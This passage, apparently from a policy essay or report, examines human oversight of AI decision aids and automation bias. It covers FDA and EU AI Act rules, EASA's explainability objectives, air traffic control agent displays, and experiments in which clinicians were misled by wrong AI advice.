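1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic or monitoring equipment.
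2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional "to independently review the basis" for its recommendations, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* quotes the criterion, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

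Software that fails a criterion is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as "device" decision support, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The maker may then have to show evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling it. Makers therefore have a strong commercial reason to show doctors the basis of each recommendation. But the fourth criterion depends on what the software is intended to enable, so the maker does not have to show that doctors actually review the basis, or that they reject bad recommendations when they do.

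The current FDA guidance dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January, according to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Until 2026, the FDA considered time-critical decisions under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency moved them to the fourth because a professional may not be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently when a decision is urgent. CITI Program, a training organisation, says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions generally fails the fourth criterion.

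Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that the move was not the relaxation some readers took it to be, because the guidance still classes software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours as a device. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", and Covington regards its meaning as an open question. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is.

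The FDA's reasoning fits the controller with twenty seconds to respond, but a doctor could study a page of reasons in far less than 24 hours. The FDA may be thinking of how quickly treatment must start, or of how little time a busy doctor has for each patient. Without a definition, a developer has to guess from examples.

### A warning of patient deterioration

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that reads each ward patient's vital signs and blood results every fifteen minutes. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of serious deterioration in the next twelve hours and lists the three measurements that affected the score most. At 70 it alerts the nurse in charge. At three in the morning it gives one patient a score of 35, but her nurse thinks she looks ill. The patient takes a beta blocker, which slows the heart and can hide a warning sign, and the tool has no access to prescriptions.

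In Europe, software like this would normally count as a medical device in its own right, and device law requires outside assessment for most software that guides treatment. The tool would then be high-risk under Annex I, and Article 14 would apply from 2 August 2028, subject to any limits the Commission sets. If the hospital also used it to rank patients arriving in the emergency department, Annex III, which lists emergency patient triage, might also apply.

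The instructions would have to state the tool's accuracy, such as the share of deteriorating patients it misses at a threshold of 70. The instructions would also have to say that beta blockers make the score less reliable, if the provider knew or could foresee this. To interpret the output correctly, the nurse must know whether a score of 35 means a 35 per cent chance of deterioration or only that the patient ranks above 35 per cent of others on the ward. A 35 per cent chance would be alarming, but that ranking might not be. The list of three measurements gives neither the tool's accuracy nor the meaning of the score, and it cannot show the effect of a drug that the tool has no data on.

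The nurse must also be able to call the emergency team without waiting for an alert. Because the tool has raised no alarm, the danger is an error of omission, so training on automation bias should teach staff that the absence of an alert does not mean the patient is safe. The hospital needs staff who can still score patients by hand if it is to stop the tool safely. The tool's log might show only a score of 35 and no alert, so anyone reviewing the night later would have to find the nurse's call in the patient's notes.

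In the United States the same tool would almost certainly be a device. It might fail the first criterion if it analysed a continuous signal from a bedside monitor. Even if it used only occasional readings, the FDA already treats software that makes a 24-hour prediction as a device, and a twelve-hour warning is more urgent. Showing more reasons would probably not change its status. A program that suggests a drug at a routine appointment and shows the guideline behind the suggestion could meet all four criteria and avoid regulation as a device.

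So in Europe the tool's maker would have to help the nurse interpret the score. In the United States, the FDA would still regulate the tool as a device, because it would consider the explanation too weak a safeguard on its own. Its review could also cover labelling and ease of use. The American approach seems more realistic about urgent decisions, but it exempts software for less urgent decisions from device regulation on the basis of explanations, without requiring anyone to measure how those explanations affect doctors.

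### Awareness of a bias is not resistance to it

Critics of Article 14 object that it requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias without specifying how to measure success. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the law should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly. They also point out that the duty falls mainly on providers, although the work setting, which deployers control, also contributes to the bias.

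A provider could satisfy clause (b) on paper without making patients any safer. Suppose nurses take a course on automation bias and all pass a quiz. In a simulation with 40 falsely low scores, they call for help in 16 cases both before and after the course. The nurses are now aware of the bias, but they don't catch more errors. The other clauses are easier to test, because an examiner can ask a nurse what a score of 35 means or watch her switch the tool off.

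The usual reply is that standards and the provider's own testing must fill the gap. EU product law commonly works this way, with good reason, since a single pass mark could not suit both a hospital ward and a water-treatment plant. Article 14 of the Act also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as requiring results. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define beforehand, so a provider could set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors.

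The contents list that DIN published for the draft oversight standard includes subclauses on reaction time, overload, interpreting outputs, reviewing decisions afterwards and testing for automation bias. But the subclauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it together take up less than a page, which leaves little room for a test protocol. The standard will need at least to specify what kind of errors to test, how many, and on whom.

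Such testing needs many trials to give a precise result. In the nurses' simulation, 16 catches out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 25 to 55 per cent, and narrowing this to five points either side would take about 370 wrong scores. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that experiments can show whether oversight works, but they depend on the setting and take far more resources than checklists, which may not show it. Providers under commercial pressure will probably prefer checklists if the standard allows them.

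The choice therefore gives considerable power to the people who write the standards. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make their work more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), which disclaims any legal interpretation, recommends that automated decision systems give confidence scores and "a clear rationale" for how they reached a decision, so that operators can judge whether the logic is sound. It also recommends that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were making the decisions alone. To follow this advice with the deterioration tool, the hospital would have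 to plan for falsely low scores on the assumption that nurses will usually accept them.

That second recommendation may do more for safety than the first. The experiment by Matschak and colleagues suggested that a clear rationale can make a wrong score more persuasive. Experiments with doctors test more directly whether such aids help them catch errors. The EDPS defines effective oversight by its positive impact on outcomes, much as Gaube and colleagues do.

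Even a good test by the provider would not show how well nurses catch wrong scores in the hospital's daily work. Nurses in a simulation know they are being watched and may have only one patient to think about, while a nurse on a night shift may have a dozen and may have seen hundreds of correct scores that week. Article 26 requires the hospital, as deployer, to give her training, authority and support, but it does not require the hospital to find out how many wrong scores she catches.

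## Aviation's explanation requirements, and two air traffic control agents tested with controllers

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting AI requirements for civil aviation, which will apply through aviation law. EASA has already described what an explanation must do in more detail than the AI Act does. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, a guidance document on machine learning from March 2024, sets ten objectives, none of them binding yet, for the explanations that an AI system gives pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers.

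In that document, EASA defines explainability as the capability to give understandable, reliable and relevant information at a suitable time and in suitable detail. The ten objectives concern operational explainability, which is meant for end users.

EASA says that explanations help end users to build trust in the system, anticipate its behaviour and understand its decisions. It lists finding errors as a use only for developers and investigators, although a controller may be the last person able to stop a bad clearance. One of the ten objectives partly fills this gap.

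### Ten objectives and five attributes

The objectives run from EXP-10 to EXP-19 and address the "applicant", the company seeking approval. Under EXP-10, the applicant should work out how far each output that matters to the user's task needs explaining. The next seven objectives cover five attributes, which EASA chose so that people could assess explainability in practice:

- Understandability (EXP-11): the explanation is clear and unambiguous, and the user can grasp it in the context of the task and act on it.
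- Relevance (EXP-12): the user can use the explanation to assess whether a decision or action is appropriate.
- Level of abstraction (EXP-13 and EXP-14): the amount of detail suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. If the system allows customisation, users can change the amount themselves.
- Timeliness (EXP-15 and EXP-16): the explanation arrives when the user needs it, and the user can ask for more.
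- Validity (EXP-17): the applicant ensures that the explanation is valid.

The last two objectives concern warnings. A machine-learning system is dependable only in the conditions its designers specified and tested. EASA calls these conditions the system's operational design domain. EXP-18 calls for training in what to do when monitoring shows that the system has left that domain or that its confidence has changed. EXP-19 calls for warning users about unsafe operating conditions in time for them to act. The Gettysburg's crew lacked this kind of warning when their identification equipment failed.

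EASA suggests six kinds of content for a relevant explanation: the goal of the decision, the assumptions behind the system's training, its usual way of reasoning, the features of the situation it took into account, any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk, and the sources of its data. Sources matter, for example, when two pilots may be reading weather information from different places and need to know it. The six are examples of what an explanation might contain, and nobody could read them all in twenty seconds.

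EXP-17 is one sentence long, does not define "valid", and comes with no suggested way of showing compliance. If it requires the explanation to reflect what actually produced the output, it may be the hardest of the ten to meet.

Most of the ten objectives require the applicant to define, design or ensure something. None specifies what share of wrong outputs users must catch.

### How the need changes with the system's authority

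EASA sorts AI systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the person makes every decision and carries out every action. A Level 2 system can choose and carry out actions itself, but the person oversees it throughout and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with remote human monitoring or none.

| Level | One of EASA's examples | Explanation the end user needs |
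|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | AI that analyses climb profiles inside a conflict-detection tool | No more than with existing systems |
| 1B: help with decisions | An assistant that proposes a diversion or a route | Enough to decide whether to use the proposal |
| 2A: cooperation | Automatic configuration of an aircraft for landing | Feedback on what the system decides and does, kept short enough to absorb |
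| 2B: collaboration | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A: action with a human safeguard | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override when necessary |
| 3B: action without supervision | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

In September 2026 EASA (2026) told a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that its scheme also has a Level 0, for software that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with an end user.

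Even Level 1A, the lowest level in the table, carries some risk. EASA expects a Level 1A system to leave the user's work unchanged, so it sees no need for new explanations. But if the AI inside a conflict-detection tool overestimates how fast a heavily loaded aircraft can climb, the tool may miss a conflict, and the controller cannot check the climb rate it assumed. EASA would rely on existing interface design rules, which exist for cockpits. It acknowledges that no current requirement makes human factors part of equipment design across all of air traffic control, so designers there would have to turn to voluntary guidance.

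Level 3A has the opposite problem. Someone managing eight drones may have paid no attention to one of them for half an hour when it starts to divert. Before overriding it, they need to know where it is, what it is about to do and why, which is a lot to take in when they have the least time. In its 2024 table, EASA says only that they will need "the appropriate level of explanation or information".

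### Explanations before and after the event

EASA also counts what users learn in training as explainability, which it calls "latent" explainability. A person who knows how a system works can use that knowledge later to interpret its behaviour, even if the screen shows no explanation. For example, a controller who has learned that the conflict tool takes no input from the radio can see why it hasn't accounted for a pilot's report.

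Latent knowledge takes no time to read, so it suits urgent decisions. But it goes out of date when engineers retrain the model or an airline changes its settings. EASA suggests telling users about such settings before they start work. Asking people to supply the system's reasons themselves is also risky, because after months of good recommendations, a controller may find a plausible reason for a bad one.

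During operations, EASA wants the explanation to come before an action that affects the conduct of the flight. For example, the crew should know before an AI system lowers the landing gear, because the extra drag changes how the aircraft performs and the action could startle them. Information about long-term strategy can come while the system is acting. Explanations may come afterwards if the applicant can justify the delay, if the user asks for them, or if the designers want to restore the user's understanding of the situation.

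Explanations may also come afterwards when time is short, because EASA sees no need for or benefit from real-time explanations then. A person with five seconds can look at the traffic or read about the recommendation, but probably cannot do both well. Delaying the explanation makes sense at Level 2, where the system can act without waiting for anyone to read it. At Level 1B, the controller has to accept or reject the recommendation before anything happens, so a later explanation cannot inform that choice. A designer who postpones the explanation at this level should assume that the controller will miss most errors that training and the radar picture do not reveal, and should find another safeguard.

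A delayed explanation can still help with the next decision if it is recorded. Another of EASA's objectives, EXP-09, calls for recording the data needed to explain the system's behaviour and "its interactions with the end user". This goes further than the logging rules in Article 12 of the AI Act because it covers the user's responses. EASA suggests recording voice communications or images of the workstation if necessary to establish when a person and a system stopped working well together. An investigator could then find out whether a controller had opened the detailed explanation before accepting a bad clearance.

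### What is binding and what is still a proposal

| Text | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302, on cockpit design for large aeroplanes | Predates the AI guidance | In use for certification, not specific to AI |
| Regulation (EU) 2017/373, on air traffic management | 2017 | Binding, but has no human-factors rules for equipment design |
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Guidance |
| Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Proposed specifications |
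| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Draft guidance |

Issue 02 can still affect a company before any new rule takes effect, because EASA may apply parts of it to a particular certification project. Under Issue 02, EASA will also at first refuse machine learning in items at the highest assurance levels, which apply to software whose failure would do the most harm.

NPA 2025-07 is the first step towards formal rules. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses by 10 September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, such as air traffic control.

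The attributes seem to have carried over from the guidance to the proposal. Halldale's *Heads of Training Push for AI Oversight; EASA Sets Out Its Response*, an article in the training trade press, lists relevance, validity, level of detail and timing among the NPA's requirements for explanations, with some decisions explained beforehand and others afterwards. A slide by Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, appears to show over-reliance moving from the ethics objectives to the human factors objectives. This may matter for automation bias, because display designers are more likely to deal with over-reliance there.

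Proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error). EASA (2026) accepted comments on it until 12 August.

Companies already describe products in similar terms. Ryan reports that Kairós Aeroespacial, a finalist in an EASA competition, intends its cockpit assistant to let the crew trace its reasoning. But a crew could trace the reasoning without noticing that it was based on an old weather report.

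### An explanation requirement for a heading change

Suppose a northbound and an eastbound airliner are flying at 480 knots at the same altitude, on crossing tracks. The northbound aircraft is 40 nautical miles from the crossing point and the eastbound one is 41.5. If nobody acts, they will pass about 1.1 miles apart in five minutes, well under the 5-mile minimum. The tool proposes that the eastbound aircraft turn ten degrees right. It would then pass behind the northbound one, coming no closer than 6.1 miles.

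The northbound pilot has just told the controller that he is slowing by 30 knots because of turbulence. The tool receives no radio input, so its calculation still uses 480 knots. At the lower speed, the proposed turn would leave only 4.5 miles of separation. The proposal looks reasonable and solves most of the problem, but the controller should not issue it. A fifteen-degree turn would leave about 7 miles.

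EASA gives conflict detection and resolution as an example of Level 2A. Here the controller makes the decision and speaks to the pilot, so the tool is at Level 1B. With invented figures, its explanation requirement might read as follows:

- Understandability: the tool draws the new track on the radar picture, labelled "Right 10, passes 6.1 miles behind", with a line to the other aircraft. In 95 per cent of trials, controllers can say within five seconds which aircraft turns, which way, and which aircraft it avoids.
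- Relevance: the label gives the speed assumed for each aircraft, the predicted distance with and without the turn, and any third aircraft within ten miles of the new track. Trials include proposals that rest on a wrong speed. There is one pass mark for rejecting unsafe turns and another for accepting sound ones.
- Level of abstraction: the drawn track and two short lines of text appear by default. A click shows why the tool chose a turn over a climb. Controllers can add detail, but they cannot hide the assumed speeds.
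- Timeliness: the explanation appears together with the proposal. The proposal disappears as soon as the turn would no longer keep the aircraft five miles apart.
- Validity: if the label gives the northbound aircraft as the reason for the turn, deleting that aircraft from the tool's input makes the tool withdraw or change the proposal.

In this example, each minute of delay reduces separation by about one mile, so the ten-degree turn is no longer enough after roughly 65 seconds. A controller who spends twenty seconds deciding has time to pass on the instruction, but one who opens the detailed explanation and thinks about it before calling the pilot may not.

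EXP-18 and EXP-19 add a requirement for conditions the tool cannot handle. For instance, when thunderstorms force pilots to choose their own routes through a sector, the tool might display "Weather deviations: proposals unreliable". Controllers would practise working without the tool.

The wrong proposal could meet four of the five attributes. The controller would understand it, receive it on time and in suitable detail, and see an accurate account of how the tool produced it. Only the fifth attribute, relevance, requires the display to show the number 480 beside an aircraft whose pilot has just said that he is slowing down. Even then, the controller has to connect the two, so the trials need to count the turns that controllers reject as well as their correct answers about the display.

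### Trust as a reason for showing less

Under EXP-13, the right amount of detail in an explanation depends partly on how much the user trusts the system. EASA reasons that users who trust it may accept less detail, while those who don't may ask for more to build trust and accept the decision. If designers follow this reasoning, the users who are least likely to question the system will also have the least information for doing so.

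A controller who has seen 2,000 sound proposals in six months might use the customisation that EXP-14 allows to reduce the explanation to a drawn track, which would remove the assumed speeds from the screen. If the northbound pilot then reported that he was slowing down, the controller would hear him but have no assumed speed on the display to compare with his report. The long run of good results that justified the shorter explanation also leads to learned carelessness.

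EASA's September 2026 paper warns that people can trust a system too much or too little, and that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The agency's 2024 concept paper notes that an explanation may report a malfunction, which gives the user no more reason to trust the system. But the concept paper calls its work on trust and explainability preliminary, and its guidance on how detailed explanations should be does not mention automation bias.

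The concept paper defends shorter explanations on grounds of workload, since detail has a "cognitive cost" and a long explanation does not help someone who cannot absorb it. This is a serious objection to giving everyone more to read. If a tool makes 40 proposals an hour and each explanation takes ten seconds to read, the controller spends nearly seven minutes of every hour reading, mostly about proposals that are right. During those minutes, they may miss a conflict that the tool has not detected. A controller may also be right to trust a very accurate tool.

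Controllers' workload is a good reason to keep explanations short, but not a reason to choose what stays in them based on trust. The assumed speed is worth keeping because controllers can read it in about a second and may notice an error. The tool's general account of how it weighs fuel against delay can be cut first, since it takes longer to read and doesn't help them find errors.

Designers could also vary the detail with the risk of error, since EASA allows systems to adapt their explanations to the context within limits set in advance. The tool might show the assumed speeds in larger type whenever the predicted margin is under two miles, as it is in the example. This works only for risks the tool can detect. It would not detect the turbulence, which is a reason to show the speeds in every case.

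Under HF-02, a related objective for more advanced systems, the system should reinforce the user's situation awareness, and EASA considers it reasonable for users to consult the system for this purpose. That would save time when the system is right. But a controller who checks the tool's proposal against the tool's own picture of the traffic has not checked it independently. Similarly, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado treated the lack of an identification reply as confirmation, although the computer had already used the missing reply to classify the track.

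### Hawk and Falcon

Researchers on Britain's Project Bluebird have begun to ask controllers what they can learn from such displays. The project, a partnership between the air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that could propose clearances. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two of these agents handle simulated traffic.

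Hawk follows rules and plans no further than its next clearance. Falcon uses optimisation, a mathematical search for the best plan. When an aircraft enters the sector, Falcon looks for its most efficient route and identifies other aircraft in the way. It then adds any aircraft that affect those, and plans for the group together.

After discussions with controllers, the researchers chose to display "relevant aircraft" and the agent's plan. Relevant aircraft are those that limit what a selected aircraft can safely and efficiently do, and coloured circles marked them on the radar picture. Magenta lines showed Falcon's plan. Hawk has no plan to show, but a scrolling list of recent clearances let controllers judge whether it was behaving as if it had one. Controllers already work with both ideas, so they did not have to learn how the software represents traffic.

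The researchers asked the controllers to think aloud, commenting on what they saw as they watched. Unlike a score at the end of a session, this method shows which part of a display someone is using and where their understanding fails.

In one case Hawk marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster aircraft was following it. The controllers disagreed because the following aircraft was gaining at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing". At that rate, an aircraft starting ten miles behind would take 25 minutes to reach the five-mile minimum. The display helped the controllers work out that Hawk was too cautious about slow catch-ups, an error that engineers could correct.

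The controllers could not explain why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft called AKK8 when they thought it could have gone back to following its own route. They called this "over controlling". Seeing the relevant aircraft helped them when Hawk had misjudged one, but it helped less when they could find no reason in the traffic for Hawk to keep intervening.

Falcon gave controllers more information, and they found it harder to interpret. They liked having a complete plan for each aircraft, but one said the display was "a lot to interpret". Some of the difficulty probably comes from how Falcon plans. It may turn one aircraft to make room for a second, which has to avoid a third, so the reason for a turn can be an aircraft that the first will never meet. Checking a joint plan also means checking pairs of aircraft, and the number of pairs rises from three with three aircraft to fifteen with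 six. A full and accurate display of Falcon's plan can therefore fail EASA's test for level of abstraction, and Procter and colleagues conclude that displays need to better match the agent's complexity.

The controllers did not trust an agent simply because they could see what it was doing. When an agent repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft, one controller described "a sort of increasing amount of negativity towards it". Procter and colleagues observe that controllers may not trust even a transparent and safe agent if it does not control traffic to their professional standards. In this study the displays gave controllers grounds for distrust, which is useful if the distrust is deserved. But a controller annoyed by clumsy clearances may begin to reject good ones.

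It is unknown how often that would happen, because the controllers only watched and did not accept or reject clearances. The study therefore did not measure how many wrong clearances they would have overridden or how many right ones they would have let through. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary and do not say how many controllers took part. They designed the sessions to improve the displays and had no comparison group working without the displays. Controllers who are discussing each clearance probably look at it more closely than they would on a normal shift.

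The errors they report also concern caution and style. It would be more dangerous if the agent failed to mark a relevant aircraft. To catch this, a controller would have to notice a missing circle, which is probably harder than disagreeing with one that is there. A follow-up study could plant such errors in simulated traffic and have the same controllers work with and without the display.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

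A display can show Hawk's rules and Falcon's search, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning may have neither. It tries actions and gradually learns from rewards and penalties which ones work well.

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a small neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. The aircraft crosses a square 40 nautical miles wide, with the circular zone, five miles in radius, at its centre. At each step the network can turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or keep it straight. The network loses 200 points if the aircraft enters the zone and gains up to 200 if it reaches the target. For each possible action, the network estimates a Q-value, which is the total expected reward from then on, and it chooses the action with the highest Q-value.

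To explain a choice, Mehmeti and colleagues calculated how sensitive the highest Q-value was to each input:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here s stands for the inputs, which are the aircraft's position, its heading, its distance from the target and the location of the zone. A bar chart shows the result for each input. On a sample flight of about 315 steps, the bars for the zone's location were tallest between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft passed close to the zone. After that, the bar for the target was tallest. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as the agent shifting its priority from safety to reaching its goal.

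The bars do not show why the agent turned left and not right, which is what a controller is most likely to ask. Suppose that moving the aircraft one mile raises the value of a left turn from 100 to 110 and the value of a right turn from 90 to 100. The bar for position would be tall because the highest value changed a lot. But the left turn leads by 10 points both before and after the move, so the change in position does not affect the choice between them. A chart of what affects the difference between the two values would be more useful.

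The bars for the no-fly zone warrant particular caution. The zone never moves in the simulation as described, so the network could not learn how to respond if it did. The network's sensitivity to the zone's coordinates could be a by-product of training, even though the bars rise when a person would expect them to.

No controllers saw these charts, and the one aircraft had no other traffic to avoid. Mehmeti and colleagues call the method preliminary and plan to add counterfactuals and reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward into its sources. A reward decomposition might read "Left: loses 8 points for the longer route, gains 60 for staying clear of the zone". A controller could disagree with either figure, much as the Bluebird controllers disagreed with Hawk about TomJet.

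## Doctors working with faulty diagnostic AI

Medical researchers take cases with a known diagnosis, attach wrong AI advice to some, and record how often doctors still reach the right answer. The Bluebird study could not make a similar count of the bad clearances that controllers would have stopped.

### Heat maps of a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took an online survey. They read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included each patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia,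 heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

Clinicians assessed the first two patient vignettes without AI, to establish a baseline. The next six came with an AI model's ratings for the three diseases. A standard model produced the ratings for three of these vignettes, and a model that the researchers had trained to be biased produced them for the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heat maps on the X-rays. The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors, reports that a ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

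Without AI, the clinicians got 73.0 per cent of their assessments right (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The AI changed this as follows:

| Model | Explanation | Change in accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased | Heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

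The biased model caused about one extra error in every nine assessments. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of the heat maps in these cases at 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may therefore have slightly increased errors, and even at the top of that range they would have prevented less than two-thirds of the errors the biased model added.

The heat maps did contain evidence of the bias. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces a heat map from such a model, with colour over the collar bones, chest bones and vertebrae. The model was picking up signs of age such as low bone density. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so a clinician who saw that bones had influenced the rating had good reason to ignore it. The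 patient in the picture did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway.

According to The Hospitalist, the loss of accuracy without explanations came mainly from lower specificity: clinicians more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. These are errors of commission, which an explanation might prevent. But clinicians could benefit from the heat map only if they saw that the colour lay outside the lungs, knew that colour marks what influenced the rating, and concluded that the rating was poor evidence about this patient's lungs. They also had to work out for themselves that bone was related to age, because the map did not indicate age. The accuracy figures do not show at which of these steps most clinicians stopped.

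The US exemption for decision support that doctors can review depends on the assumption that professionals will reject a bad recommendation if they can see its basis. In this experiment, most of the harm remained even when clinicians could see that the basis was irrelevant. The exemption does not, however, cover software that analyses X-rays.

Heat maps may also add little when the AI is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time on their own, 87.7 per cent with the AI's answer and 88.5 per cent with a heat map as well. The last increase was not statistically significant.

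### Wrong suggestions and experienced readers

Jabbour and colleagues tested clinicians who treat patients, but specialists in reading images might be harder to mislead. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category for each image. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave them reason to trust the system, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

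| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On the twelve mammograms where the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers rated an average of two or three correctly, and very experienced readers rated five or six. When the suggestions were correct, the three groups' accuracy was within three percentage points of each other. A head of department who saw only the results for correct suggestions would conclude that junior and senior readers were equally safe with the tool.

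Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists' readings with correct and incorrect AI suggestions, but had no unaided readings for comparison. The gap between the two therefore overstates the harm from incorrect suggestions, since the correct ones probably helped. Still, the less experienced groups misread three-quarters of the mammograms that came with incorrect suggestions, and it is hard to believe they would have misread that many without the AI.

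Experience seems to protect scan readers from some AI errors more than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers looking for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Some of the AI's findings were false. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false findings "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 ratings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. The false findings included unusual but harmless shapes, such as an artery that divides and rejoins, and a specialist has probably seen enough of these to recognise them. Thirty ratings per group is too few to show that experts are immune.

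AI can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark an abnormality. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports an eye-tracking study in which the AI missed cancers. The readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 to 39 per cent. They looked at the cancers less often and for less time. An explanation of the AI's findings would not have helped, because the AI had not marked these cancers.

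### An AI that gets worse

Medical AI can also deteriorate after a hospital has come to trust it, for instance when a new scanner produces images unlike those in its training data. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine on 13 November 2026, reports a randomised trial of whether doctors would notice. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 per cent to 60, then 50 and finally zero. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sounds and the visual cues.

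The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent at the start to about 58 per cent at the end. At the start, they were less accurate than the AI they were checking. If the AI was right in 90 cases out of 100 and the physicians were right in 81, they must have been wrong in at least nine cases that the AI got right. At the end, every AI answer was wrong, so the physicians had to override the AI to make a correct diagnosis. They did so in about 58 cases out of 100, which is far from blind deference. Deference may not explain all of the other 42 cases either, because the mismatched cues may have made them hard for anyone.

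The physicians were much worse at noticing that the system had changed. Only six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) volunteered that it had deteriorated, and 18 (37.5 per cent) said so when asked directly. Some physicians must have rejected one answer after another in the last block without concluding that the AI was failing.

An explanation of a single answer would not have shown the doctors the trend. They needed something closer to the warnings EASA's objectives call for when a system leaves the conditions it was designed for, and a hospital can provide these more easily than any one doctor. Neely reports that the researchers favour controls at the level of the organisation, which can look for patterns across thousands of decisions. For example, a hospital that checks 200 of the AI's answers against confirmed diagnoses each month would expect about 20 errors at 90 per cent reliability and 80 at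 60 per cent. It could see the difference within a month. A doctor could not see it from five such cases, especially without ever learning the outcome of three.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One group of physicians in the heart-sound trial had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they think the problem through. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic time-outs for this purpose before AI. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the technique to AI advice. They argued that people rarely analyse each explanation and instead decide how far to follow the AI from a general impression of its competence, so a better explanation will not help unless something makes them read it.

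In their experiment, 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate and similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, the carbohydrate each replacement would save and how similar the flavours were. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. Participants could see this error by comparing the list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that the rice on the plate was not listed.

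Buçinca and colleagues compared three forcing designs with this ordinary display and a version with a confidence figure. In the first, participants answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Share picking the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
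|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

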